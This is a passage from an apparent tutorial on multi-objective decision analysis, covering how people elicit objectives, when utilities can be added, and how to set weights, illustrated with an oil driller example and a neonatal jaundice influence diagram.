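A master list may tempt people to tick anything that sounds sensible, which would make their unaided lists look less complete than they were. As a check, the researchers included an irrelevant objective in the internship students' rating task, and it scored only 2.9. This suggests that the students rated carefully, but the item was not on the master list, so its score doesn't show how carefully they ticked. Participants were also generous in matching objectives, which made the unaided lists look more complete than they were. One participant, for example, counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as "helps me make good networking contacts".

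Keeney found a similar gap outside the classroom. In 1995 he began helping the disc drive maker Seagate Technology set objectives for its new software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, which the managers agreed represented what the company wanted. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had mentioned more than half.

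The researchers deliberately counted means and ends together, so the internship list includes both "enhances my resume" and "is enjoyable to do". These figures therefore don't mean that a typical diagram is missing half its value nodes. A decision maker who forgets a means may miss a good alternative, but forgetting an end distorts the comparison of all the alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists led to worse decisions.

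Asking people only to review their lists of objectives helps little. In Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship and then received one of six prompts. Students asked only to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Those also told that people typically miss half of their objectives, and that further thought helps, added 2.77. Those given the same message and asked for at least nine more objectives added 4.87. Across all the prompts, the added objectives were as important to the students as their original ones.

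Examples, however, can lead people to miss more objectives. Another experiment in the follow-up analysed 158 students beginning an MBA, some of whom saw four sample objectives before writing their own. These students later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. A third group, who wrote under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who had no help, but missed just as many. Their lists were longer because their objectives were more specific. This could also explain some of the gains from the prompts, which were measured by counting what students wrote.

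Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their objectives alone, then try to double the list, and only then look at other people's lists or a template. They also suggest that analysts ask why each objective is important. For an influence diagram, the answers show which objectives belong at value nodes and which belong upstream.

### Objectives that can be dropped

Each added objective needs an attribute, probabilities and an exchange rate with the other objectives. Splitting one objective into several can also change the weight that people give it. The modeler can leave an objective out if including it cannot change the best policy.

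When values add up, the modeler can test whether including a doubtful objective could change the best policy. The modeler finds the best policy without that objective and notes its lead over the runner-up. If the objective's value could never differ between any two policies by as much as that lead, the best policy will stay the same. An upper limit on the difference is enough, so the modeler doesn't have to measure the objective precisely.

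Suppose the villagers also dislike the noise of the trucks, and noise could change the difference in value between any two of the driller's policies by at most $500. At $1,000 per tonne of emissions, drilling without testing leads the runner-up by $860, so he can ignore the noise. At $1,400 per tonne, it leads doing nothing by only $120, so noise could change which policy is best. He therefore has to check the whole range of prices he considers reasonable, and check again when someone proposes a new alternative, such as a night shift.

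Another way to find overlapping objectives is to look for attributes that rise and fall together. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, use correlations for this, along with a procedure for screening objectives by relevance, and test their methods on data from two completed cases. Correlation is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that an objective is redundant. If each tonne of emissions causes $1,000 worth of illness and $600 worth of crop loss, the two harms are perfectly correlated, but both are real. Together they cost $1,600 per tonne, which means the driller should leave the site alone. If he dropped crop loss as redundant, he would drill without testing and end up $2,720 worse off than if he did nothing. He can safely use one attribute for both harms only if its price includes both.

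### Stakeholders who disagree about ends

*Multiple-Objective Decision Analysis Involving Multiple Stakeholders* describes two ways to represent several parties. If the parties share objectives and differ only in how important they consider each objective, they can use the same hierarchy of objectives with different weights, as in a study of water planning in Arizona. If their objectives are too different, each party gets its own hierarchy. Examples include the choice of a tuna supplier as seen by StarKist, environmentalists and the San Diego fishing fleet.

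Analysts can also merge separate lists later. Keller (2015) describes a case from a 1987 *Energy Policy* article in which analysts built one hierarchy for the association of German industries and another for the German Catholic Church, then combined them. Bond and colleagues similarly advise public agencies to collect each party's list, remove duplicates, and show every party where its objectives appear in the result.

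Removing duplicates is difficult when one party's means is another party's end. Suppose a public agency must decide whether the driller may use the site, and it counts his profit along with other people's concerns. The villagers care about emissions only because they cause illness, to which the villagers assign a cost of $500 a day. A conservation group assigns the same cost to illness but would also pay $1,000 per tonne to avoid emissions even if nobody became ill. Drilling untested scores $5,800 by the villagers' values and −$8,400 by the group's. The driller's double counting also gave −$8,400, but here the figure is correct because the group values both clean air and health.

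The agency can use the same chance nodes and probabilities for both parties and give each its own value nodes. The diagram then shows that the parties agree about how much illness drilling would cause but disagree about whether clean air matters for its own sake. To get a single recommendation, the agency has to take a position on that question, which can't be settled by the probabilities in the diagram. Asking the parties may not settle it either. Every extra value node for emissions makes the site look worse, so opponents of drilling have an incentive to say they value clean air for its own sake even if they value it only as a means to better health.

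## When utilities can be added across objectives

Every score in the driller's problem so far has been a sum. Adding is right only if a point of damage is equally bad for him whether the site makes him rich or ruins him, and he doesn't care whether his bad outcomes occur together or separately.

### Three conditions on preferences

The standard conditions come from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook. In the definitions below, x and x′ are levels of one group of attributes, y and y′ are levels of all the others, and ≽ means "is at least as good as".

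Preferential independence concerns outcomes that are certain. A group of attributes with levels x is preferentially independent of the others, with levels y, if (x, y) ≽ (x′, y) for one y implies (x, y′) ≽ (x′, y′) for every y′. Suppose the driller's attributes are profit, illness and crop loss. If profit and illness are preferentially independent of crop loss, and he would pay $500 to prevent a day of illness when the harvest is safe, he would also pay $500 when half of it is lost.

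Utility independence, which Keeney (1971) introduced in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, extends this to gambles. Let p and q be lotteries over the levels of one group, and let y be a fixed set of levels for the others. The group is utility independent of the others if (p, y) ≽ (q, y) for one y implies (p, y′) ≽ (q, y′) for every y′. For the driller, this means that his willingness to gamble with his profit must not depend on the damage. The condition fails if heavy damage would bring a fine that leaves him poorer and so less willing to gamble.

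Additive independence is the strongest of the three. Let p and q now be lotteries over all the attributes, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be their marginal distributions over the levels of attribute i. Additive independence holds if the decision maker is indifferent between p and q, written p ~ q, whenever pᵢ = qᵢ for every i. Preferences between lotteries then depend only on these marginal distributions, not on how likely the levels of different attributes are to occur together.

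Each condition restricts the formulas that can represent the decision maker's preferences. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the result for outcomes that are certain, and *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the results for gambles.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every group is preferentially independent of the rest (three or more attributes) | A sum, v = Σ vᵢ(xᵢ), ranks certain outcomes |
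| One group X is utility independent of the rest, Y | u = f(Y) + g(Y) × h(X), with g positive |
| Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | Multilinear: the uᵢ and all their products, each with its own constant |
| Every group is utility independent of the rest | Either a sum or a product plus a constant |
| The attributes are additively independent | A sum, u = Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ), ranks gambles |

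With two attributes, utility independence in both directions gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

where u₁ and u₂ each run from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first attribute and the worst of the second, and k₂ is the reverse. The formula is a plain sum only if k₁ + k₂ = 1.

### A test with two lotteries

The driller's payoff can range from −80 to 200 and his damage from 28 points to 0. To test whether his utilities can be added, the modeler asks him to choose between two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss.

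| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Payoff 200, damage 0 | Payoff −80, damage 28 |
| Lottery B | Payoff 200, damage 28 | Payoff −80, damage 0 |

No real site would pay 200 without damage, but the outcomes can be imaginary because the question is about his preferences. Both lotteries offer an even chance of each payoff and of each level of damage. If his utility is a sum, he must be indifferent between them.

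In the two-attribute formula, lottery A has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the constants are, because it gives an even chance of a utility of 1 or 0. Lottery B has an expected utility of (k₁ + k₂) / 2.

| k₁ and k₂ | Constant on the product | Lottery A | Lottery B | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 each | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| 0.5 each | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.6 each | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |

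A person may value health more when it comes with wealth, and wealth more when it comes with health. In Bacchus and Grove's example, a person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected utility is 2. If the person has an even chance of both or neither, it is 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are still one half each. This person always wants more health and more wealth, and both attributes are utility independent, but adding separate utilities for health and wealth would misrepresent the person's preferences.

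A driller who prefers B wants to avoid having a financial loss and damage together, so damage matters most to him on a site that loses money.

If the modeler has already confirmed that each objective is utility independent of the other, this one question is enough, because indifference then implies that k₁ + k₂ = 1. Otherwise the driller could be indifferent between these two lotteries by coincidence, so the modeler has to repeat the question with less extreme payoffs and damage.

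### Why correlations begin to matter

The expected value of a sum of utilities depends only on the distribution of each attribute by itself, so one expert could forecast the payoff and another the damage, and the modeler could add the two expected utilities. If the utility function includes the product u₁u₂, the modeler needs the probability of every combination of payoff and damage.

Suppose the driller's constants are 0.95 for payoff and 0.15 for damage, so the constant for their product is −0.10, and suppose u₁ and u₂ are linear. He prefers lottery B because its expected utility is 0.55, compared with 0.5 for the other lottery. The table compares drilling without a test to leaving the site alone.

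| | Drill without testing | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average of u₁ (payoff) | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| Average of u₂ (damage) | 0.493 | 1 |
| True average of u₁u₂ | 0.229 | 0.286 |
| First average times second | 0.176 | 0.286 |
| Expected utility, using the true average | 0.390 | 0.393 |
| Expected utility, multiplying the averages | 0.396 | 0.393 |

The decision maker should not drill, but an analyst who multiplied the averages of the two attributes would advise him to. A dry site gives the worst result on both attributes, so they are good or bad together more often than they would be if they were independent.

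Whether utilities add affects which mistakes in a diagram are harmless. Suppose a modeler replaces Oil content with two unconnected chance nodes, one for the payoff from drilling and one for the damage, and gives each the right probabilities. The diagram gives the right answer for a driller who does not test and whose utilities add, but not for a driller whose utility has a product term, because it no longer shows that payoff and damage have a common cause.

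### More than two attributes

If every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, and utility is not a sum, it has the multiplicative form

1 + K × u = (1 + K × k₁u₁) × (1 + K × k₂u₂) × … × (1 + K × kₙuₙ)

This is Bacchus and Grove's product plus a constant, rescaled so that u runs from 0 to 1. The constants kᵢ determine K, so it doesn't have to be judged separately. Setting every utility to 1 gives 1 + K = (1 + K × k₁) × … × (1 + K × kₙ), and K is the nonzero solution above −1. K is negative if the constants sum to more than 1 and positive if they sum to less than 1. If they sum to exactly 1, the utilities add.

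Suppose the driller has constants of 0.4 for each of profit, illness and crop loss. K is then about −0.44. If all three start at their worst levels, raising one to its best level adds 0.40 to his utility, raising a second adds 0.33, and raising the third adds 0.27, so each success is worth less to him when he already has others.

With five attributes, this form has five constants to assess, while the multilinear form has 31 that must sum to 1 and so requires 30 judgments. The drawback is that a single number, K, governs every interaction, so the driller cannot treat profit and illness as reinforcing each other while treating illness and crop loss as substitutes.

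Product forms also require bounded utilities. In the two-attribute formula, any increase in u₂ is multiplied by k₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁. If u₁ could grow or fall without limit, this multiplier would eventually change sign, and the driller would start to prefer more damage. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves more generally that if utility has no upper or lower bound, forms of this kind either reverse some preferences or reduce to a sum.

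### Adding overlapping groups

Often only some of the attributes interact. Suppose the driller minds illness more when profit is low, and minds noise more when people are ill in bed, but sees no other connection between profit and noise. His utility can then be

u = u₁(profit, illness) + u₂(illness, noise)

A generalised additive utility is a sum over possibly overlapping groups of attributes, u = Σ uⱼ(x_Cⱼ), where Cⱼ is the j-th group and x_Cⱼ gives the levels of its attributes. It requires only conditional additive independence, which is weaker than additive independence. For example, profit and noise need to pass the lottery test only when illness is held fixed, whatever its level. The table of values within each group can take any form.

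An influence diagram represents this with value nodes that share parents. One value node has arcs from Profit and Illness, another has arcs from Illness and Noise, and the program adds their results. The driller's first multi-objective diagram had this structure, since its payoff and damage nodes share Drill and Oil content as parents. Bacchus and Grove note that influence diagram researchers, including Tatman and Shachter, had started from such sums without explaining which preferences justify them.

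To find the groups, the modeler can draw an undirected graph with a link between any two attributes that interact directly. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has such a graph in which two sets of attributes are conditionally additively independent given a third if and only if every path between them passes through the third. Each set of mutually linked attributes that can't be enlarged without including an unlinked pair becomes the parents of one value node.

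With five attributes at four levels each, a chain of overlapping pairs needs four tables of 16 entries, or 64 numbers, compared with 20 for a plain sum and 1,024 for a single table. The saving disappears if all five attributes interact. Gonzales, Perny and Dubus, in *Decision Making with Multiple Objectives using GAI networks*, count the multilinear form as a special case of generalised additive utility. This is formally true, but a product of all five attributes requires a single group of five. The individual entries are also harder to interpret than in a plain sum. A value that depends on illness alone could go in either of the two nodes that include illness, so neither node by itself shows how important illness is.

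Gonzales and colleagues used this structure to compare options on several objectives. Each objective has its own generalised additive utility over the attributes, and each group in their network stores one number per objective, much as the driller's value nodes can return a payoff and a damage figure. If the utilities group the attributes differently, the method merges their graphs and forms larger groups. The network has no chance nodes, so the result of every option is known with certainty.

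The basic algorithm removes groups one at a time. It discards a partial option if another has the same levels of the attributes that the remaining groups share, is at least as good on every objective, and is better on at least one. The rest of the utility adds the same amounts to both, so the discarded option would remain worse. In a small example with seven attributes, this took 78 additions instead of 298. A faster version completes some options early, works out the best that each unfinished option could still achieve, and drops those that could not beat a finished one. It needed 38 combinations in the same example.

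They then tested the algorithms on randomly generated problems with five objectives and four levels per attribute. The last column of the table gives the time taken to find a single balanced compromise, which is the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest.

| Attributes | Undominated results | Basic algorithm | Faster version | One compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
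| 10 | 2,957 | 1.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| 16 | 33,334 | 2,051 s | 106 s | 58 s |
| 19 | 42,655 | Over 2,400 s | 1,620 s | 368 s |

With 20 attributes, neither complete search finished within the 40-minute limit, while the compromise took about eight minutes. The structure of the problem mattered as much as its size. On 20 network structures from standard benchmarks, with only two objectives and four levels per attribute, the program ran out of memory on eight. Gonzales and colleagues filled the tables with random numbers, so these results measure the time and memory needed to compute with generalised additive utilities, not how well such utilities represent real people's preferences.

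The reason for searching for compromises is also an objection to adding utilities across objectives. Suppose three options each score 100 on two objectives and 0 on the third, each failing on a different one, and a fourth scores 65 on all three. Many people would choose the fourth. A weighted sum never ranks it first, because with any weights that sum to 1, the fourth option scores 65 and at least one of the other three scores at least 66⅔.

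### Value under certainty and utility under risk

A value function ranks outcomes that are certain, so any transformation of it that keeps their order represents the same preferences. A utility function ranks gambles, and most transformations that keep the order of the outcomes change the ranking of the gambles. A driller can therefore have an additive value function and a utility function that isn't additive.

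Suppose the driller would always exchange one point of damage for $1,000, however large his profit. The value of a sure outcome to him is then his payoff minus his damage, in thousands of dollars. Lottery A gives him 200 or −108, and lottery B gives him 172 or −80. Both average 46, but A has the wider spread, so he prefers B if he is cautious. He then fails the test for additive utility, even though his tradeoffs between sure outcomes are constant.

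The modeler can handle this with a single utility curve over the value measure, u = U(v). The modeler first settles how the driller trades one attribute for another, then asks about gambles on v alone. Drilling without a test gives a net value of −88, 38 or 192, for an average of 5.8. With the curve U(v) = 1 − e^(−v/500), however, this gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 5.2, so the driller should leave the site alone.

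In the diagram, a combining node adds the payoff and the damage, and another node applies the utility curve to the total. Unlike most curves, the exponential one still lets the program solve the diagram in steps, because e^(−v/500) is the product of one factor for the payoff and one for the damage.

The modeler can ask fewer questions by using one utility curve for the total instead of a separate utility for each attribute, but this assumes that the driller's caution depends only on the total. He would have to treat a gamble worth 0 or 100 the same way whether money or damage is at stake. Some people would take chances with their own money that they would not take with a village's health, so the modeler needs a separate utility for each attribute to represent their preferences.

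Preferential independence guarantees that the value measure can be written as a sum, but Smith and Dyer warn that it doesn't justify the usual way of finding the terms. In their example, a person values a life as the product of its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. Every group of attributes is preferentially independent, and taking logarithms turns the product into a correct sum.

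If an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person naturally answers 0.6, because the improvements from 0.2 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 1 feel equally large. In the correct sum, the halfway point is 0.447. To find it, the person would have to work out how many years they would give up for each improvement and find the quality that makes the two amounts equal, which is very difficult. An analyst who uses the natural answers adds quality and the square root of length, which can rank lives wrongly. With equal weights on the full range of each, that sum ranks 50 years at quality 0.2 above 12 years at quality 0.6, although the person's own value function makes the 12 years worth almost 50% more.

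The natural answers are safe to use if the attributes also satisfy difference independence, which means that an improvement in one attribute feels equally large whatever the levels of the others. This condition fails in the example because better health is worth more in a longer life. Smith and Dyer find that analysts routinely rely on the condition without mentioning it. In one study for the US Air Force with 134 attributes, project teams agreed on the shape of each attribute's curve separately.

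Some theorists object that nobody can observe how large an improvement feels, because it doesn't correspond to any choice. Smith and Dyer show that the usual method of pricing, which seems to avoid this problem, also assumes difference independence, in another form. A fixed price of $1,000 per point means that the driller's willingness to pay for less damage doesn't depend on his profit. It also makes value linear in money, which difference independence alone does not require.

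### Whether a sum is good enough

The common defence of adding utilities is that the sum is a good enough approximation. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of slides for a course on engineering risk-benefit analysis, says that additive independence represents people's utilities reasonably well when there is little or no uncertainty, and that for complex problems it could be a "useful first-cut approximation". Keeney had already discussed simplified utility functions as approximations in 1971. The defence is plausible, but the size of the error depends on the interaction that the sum ignores.

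The driller with constants of 0.95 and 0.15 fears losing on both counts. To fit a sum to his preferences, the modeler needs a single price per point of damage, but the driller's price depends on the outcome he starts from. If the modeler measures the value of each full range with the other attribute at its worst, the price is about $1,580, and the sum correctly favors leaving the site alone. With the other attribute at its best, the price is about $590, and the sum favors testing and then drilling if the result is closed or open. That policy would leave him about $1,300 worse off than doing nothing, a small loss in a problem where $280,000 separates the best payoff from the worst.

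Ignoring a stronger interaction leads to a larger loss. Suppose campaigners attack drillers who get rich from dirty sites and ignore those who go broke, so that damage matters most when profit is high. This driller has constants of 0.70 and 0.05, which leaves 0.25 for the product. With the other attribute at its worst, his price is about $710, and maximizing the sum again means taking the soundings. Under his actual preferences, drilling without testing is best and is worth a certain gain of $3,070, while the policy that maximizes the sum is as bad as a certain loss of $2,870.

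Simulations give more general evidence, though mostly about other weaknesses of additive models. Stewart (1993) simulated methods that help people choose from a list of options by fitting a value function to their judgments. He concluded that the model must allow for curvature in the value function, which he represented with joined straight segments. An analyst who uses a straight line for every attribute can therefore go wrong even where adding is justified. *Robustness of additive value function methods in MCDM* (1996) simulates choices among undominated options, but its imaginary decision maker has preferences that satisfy additive independence for an ideal set of criteria, so it is weaker evidence about people whose objectives interact however the analyst defines them.

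More flexible curves can express a person's choices better, but those choices may then support a single recommendation less firmly. *Expressiveness and robustness measures* finds this conflict in additive models that an analyst fits to a person's choices between pairs of options. A likely reason is that a flexible model can fit the same few answers in many ways, and these may favour different options. Product terms would have the same problem, since each one adds another number to estimate from a few answers.

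These simulations concern choices from a list rather than policies in which one decision prepares for another, and none of them measures how often real people fail the lottery test. Modelers can get more direct evidence from their own diagram. After finding the best policy with a sum, they add a product term, vary its constant over the range that the driller's answers to the lottery questions allow, and solve the diagram again. If the best policy stays the same across that range, the sum is good enough for that decision.

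## Setting weights between competing objectives

Even where a sum is good enough, someone has to decide how much each objective counts in it. Asking the driller how important the environment is compared with profit does not settle this. If he answers that profit matters three times as much, he has not specified how much profit he is comparing with how much damage, so his answer does not fix an exchange rate between them.

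A weight gets its meaning from a range. The driller's payoff can run from −80 to 200, a range of 280, and his damage from 28 points to 0, a range of 28. An additive score puts both on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies each by its weight:

score = w_P × (payoff + 80) / 280 + w_D × (28 − damage) / 28

An extra thousand dollars adds w_P / 280 to the score, and an extra point of damage subtracts w_D / 28. Dividing the second by the first gives the exchange rate *p*, in thousands of dollars per point. With R for the range,

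*p* = (w_D / R_D) / (w_P / R_P) = (w_D / w_P) × (R_P / R_D)

If the modeler treats "three times as important" as a ratio of weights over these ranges, *p* is 10 / 3, or about $3,330 per point. That is more than twice the price at which the driller should leave the site alone. To drill, he would have to call profit at least 7.1 times as important as the environment, and few people who care even slightly about damage would say that. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney says the most common critical mistake in setting tradeoffs is judging importance without regard to ranges.

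### Swing weighting and exchange-rate questions

Swing weighting puts the ranges into the question:

1. The modeler fixes the worst and best level of each attribute.
2. The driller imagines the worst of everything, a loss of $80,000 and 28 points of damage.
3. He chooses the attribute he would most like to move from its worst level to its best. He picks payoff, and the modeler gives that swing 100 points.
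4. He rates the other swing, from 28 points of damage to none, against the first. He gives it 10 points.
5. The modeler divides both numbers by their total of 110, which gives weights of 0.909 and 0.091.

With weights of 10 to 1, the formula gives *p* = 0.1 × 10 = 1, or $1,000 per point. The driller can check this without the formula. He has said that avoiding 28 points of damage is worth a tenth of $280,000, which is $28,000, or $1,000 per point.

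Experts use the same procedure when ranking threats instead of policies. In *A framework for the recursive risk-ranking of foodborne zoonotic threats*, each expert weighted four kinds of impact by considering the full range of each, from maximum to minimum. The analysts kept each expert's weights separate to preserve differences of opinion.

A modeler can also ask for the exchange rate directly. In the tradeoff method, the driller compares a payoff of −80 without damage to a higher payoff with 28 points of damage, and the modeler adjusts the higher payoff until the driller finds the two equally good. If that happens at −52, the driller would give up $28,000 to avoid 28 points, and the modeler can solve the formula for the weights. In pricing out, the driller states what he would pay to avoid one point. This is quicker, but it assumes that he would pay the same amount to avoid each point.

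### Redrawing the range

Suppose the modeler replaces the driller's damage scale with a regulator's, which runs to 56 points because it also covers large spills. This site can't cause such a spill, so the driller's possible outcomes stay the same. But if the modeler leaves the weights at 10 to 1, the implied rate falls to 0.1 × 280 / 56 = 0.5, or $500 per point. The best policy then changes from drilling untested to testing first and drilling if the test result is closed or open. At the driller's real rate of $1,000 per point, that mistake costs him $860.

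The swing from 56 points to none is twice as large as the old one, so it should get 20 points instead of 10. The weights become 0.833 and 0.167, and the rate returns to 1. The driller needs to make only about half of this correction, but unless he raises the 10 points to at least 14.9, the optimal decision in the diagram is still to test. A modeler can avoid the problem by recording the exchange rate and recalculating the weights whenever the ranges change.

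### How far people adjust

In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber tested whether people adjust their weights when attribute ranges change. They varied the ranges and obtained weights with two methods, direct ratios of importance and a regression procedure that infers weights statistically from people's judgments. With both methods, people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires, though the bias was smaller with regression. Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009) reports that, on an index where 1 is a full adjustment and 0 is none, von Nitzsch and Weber's results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean in 2005.

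How the question is asked makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with tradeoff questions. Fischer argues that people take ranges into account to the extent that the task makes them compare a change in one attribute with a change in another.

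Experiments disagree on whether people adjust their weights when the range of alternatives changes. In 1990 Goldstein varied the range of rents when graduate students judged apartments, and the students adjusted their weights. Beattie and Baron found no response to ranges in five of six experiments. The exception used invented scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants couldn't relate to anything they already knew. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had already suggested a reason for the lack of response. People may have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to change their answer when someone adds or removes an option.

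Monat gives an example in which failing to adjust the weights leads to an absurd choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the analyst scales each attribute so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, although its only advantage is a price $100 or $200 lower. The most expensive car, which is best on everything else, scores 3.0. (Monat gives 0.3, but the figures add up to 3.0.) Full adjustment reduces the weight on price to 0.179, and the most expensive car wins easily. Monat also lists the weights for an adjustment index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting in Fischer's experiments. With those weights, the cheapest car still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94.

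Monat concludes that analysts should stop fitting scales to the available options. Instead, the buyer should set the ends of the price scale from experience, say at the prices that deserve a 0 and a 10, and then use ordinary importance weights. This would keep a $200 difference small, and it suits people who already have such a range in mind. But it works only if the buyer has the same range in mind when choosing the weights, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others. Monat also suspects that using swing weights with a global scale corrects for the range twice. It doesn't, because the driller's formula divides by the range to get the score, so the weight has to grow with the range to keep the exchange rate the same.

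Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, read the early experiments differently and advised analysts not to use methods that rely on importance judgments. Fischer's figures support this view. Swing and tradeoff questions are still imperfect, but they come much closer to the required adjustment than direct ratings do.

### Splitting an objective

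The number of attributes used to describe an objective also influences its weight. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) gave people three objectives described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave an objective significantly more weight when more attributes described it. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options. A likely explanation is that people more easily notice and remember what is spelled out.

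In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs propose that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes in front of them, then adjust towards their real preferences but stop too soon. Even a small shortfall can change the driller's decision. His real weight on damage is 0.091. If he starts from 0.5 and adjusts 93% of the way to that weight, he ends at 0.120, which implies $1,360 per point, and he still drills. If the modeler splits damage into harm to air and harm to land, the driller faces three attributes and starts with two thirds of the weight on damage. The same 93% adjustment leaves him at 0.131, or $1,510 per point, and he gives up the site.

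Under this model, the modeler can prevent the change by first asking for the weight of damage as a whole and then dividing it between air and land. That may introduce a different bias, since some earlier experiments suggested that people give an attribute more weight when it is higher in the hierarchy. Jacobi and Hobbs instead estimate the bias and correct the weights for it.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers had established these biases from averages over large groups of subjects. Such averages don't describe any individual, and they tend towards even weights, so they can show a pattern that few of the subjects share. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen use data from earlier experiments to show that averaging can produce different phenomena, and they also find that weights based only on the rank order of the attributes easily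 lead to biases. Their objection weakens claims about how large the bias is in a typical person, but splitting an objective may still bias its weight. A modeler who has only one driller can test for this by asking him for the weights with the objective whole and with it split.

### Whether there is a rate to discover

One view of these results is that the driller already has an exchange rate, and that poor questions measure it badly. Beattie and Baron took their results as support for a "true weight" that stays the same in every context, and speculated that it has a moral basis. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic argue that on unfamiliar questions people often have no such number, only some basic values from which they work out an answer when asked, so the question helps shape the answer.

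The experiments fit a mixture of the two views. In Beattie and Baron's studies, the range affected the weights when the scales meant nothing to the participants, as it should if they were building a judgment from whatever was in front of them. The driller knows what a dollar is worth to him, but he has probably never traded dollars for points of damage. In 1984, after people using swing weights for pollution control largely ignored the ranges, Stewart and Ely suggested that the weights may have expressed general attitudes to the criteria instead of specific tradeoffs. If so, converting the weights into dollars per point gives a precise figure for a tradeoff that nobody considered.

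The dispute affects how the modeler should handle conflicting answers. If the driller has a true rate, averaging the results of several methods should bring the modeler closer to it. If he doesn't, the average may be a number he would never accept, and the modeler should show him the conflict and let him resolve it. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy take the second approach in a 2010 review of how analysts build probability and utility models. They warn that different techniques give very different results for the same person, and recommend using several and working towards a consensus from all the answers.

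Consistency checks are easy to build in because, with three attributes, two exchange rates determine the third. If the driller would pay $500 to avoid a day of illness and $250 to save a hectare of crops, he should be willing to accept one more day of illness to save two hectares, and the modeler can ask whether he is. Von Winterfeldt, Eppel and Borcherding used similar checks with 200 subjects who weighted attributes of possible US nuclear waste sites. They compared each person's rankings with the same person's numbers, and then the weights from four methods (ratios, swings, tradeoffs and pricing out).

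Sensitivity analysis shows how precise the weights need to be. With the payoff swing at 100 points, drilling untested is the driller's best policy if the damage swing gets between 7.4 and 14.1 points. His answer of 10 is in that range, but people tend to give round numbers, and 5, 10 and 15 points each lead to a different policy. If his real rate is $1,000 per point, answering 5 costs him $860, while answering 15 makes him give up a site worth $5,800. The modeler should spend the remaining interview time on whether the answer could be as high as 15. If the driller can't narrow down his answer, he can use methods that accept incomplete weights.

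The same calculation helps when several parties share a list of objectives but disagree about weights. The analyst can solve the diagram once with each party's weights and see whether the disagreement changes the best policy.

### The jaundice diagram

Most newborns with jaundice recover without harm, but high levels of bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes it, can damage the brain or kill. Doctors treat jaundice with special lights (phototherapy) or, in severe cases, with an exchange transfusion, which replaces all the baby's blood and is risky. The Gregorio Marañón hospital in Madrid wanted help deciding which babies to admit and when to treat them, and a group at the Technical University of Madrid built an influence diagram for these decisions in a two-year project. *Structural, elicitation and computational issues faced when solving complex decision making problems* (Bielza, Gómez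 and colleagues, 2000) describes the work in detail.

The diagram has 56 chance nodes, six decision nodes and 169 arcs. Its value node combines six attributes in four groups. All the attributes except cost needed constructed scales, which the analysts developed in interviews with doctors, and with parents for the two attributes that concern parents. The last column of the table below is calculated from the constants in the third column. It shows the total utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, when one group is at its worst and all the others are at their best.

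| Group | Attributes and ranges | Constant | Utility if only this group is at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Money, 0 to 1,260 | 0.109 | 0.53 |
| Burden on parents | Inconvenience of daily visits, 0 to 2; interrupted bonding, 0 to 2 | 0.031 | 0.81 |
| Risk of admission | Infections and similar risks in hospital, 0 to 3 | 0.181 | 0.38 |
| Injuries | From treatment, 0 to 4; from bilirubin, 0 to 5 | 0.109 | 0.53 |

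The analysts tested the independence conditions in several joint sessions with three doctors. The doctors found the usual comparisons for additive independence too complicated, so the analysts checked utility independence first and then asked about one pair of coin-toss lotteries, like the driller's. The answers justified adding utilities within the last group and within the parents' group. A separate test without lotteries gave similar results.

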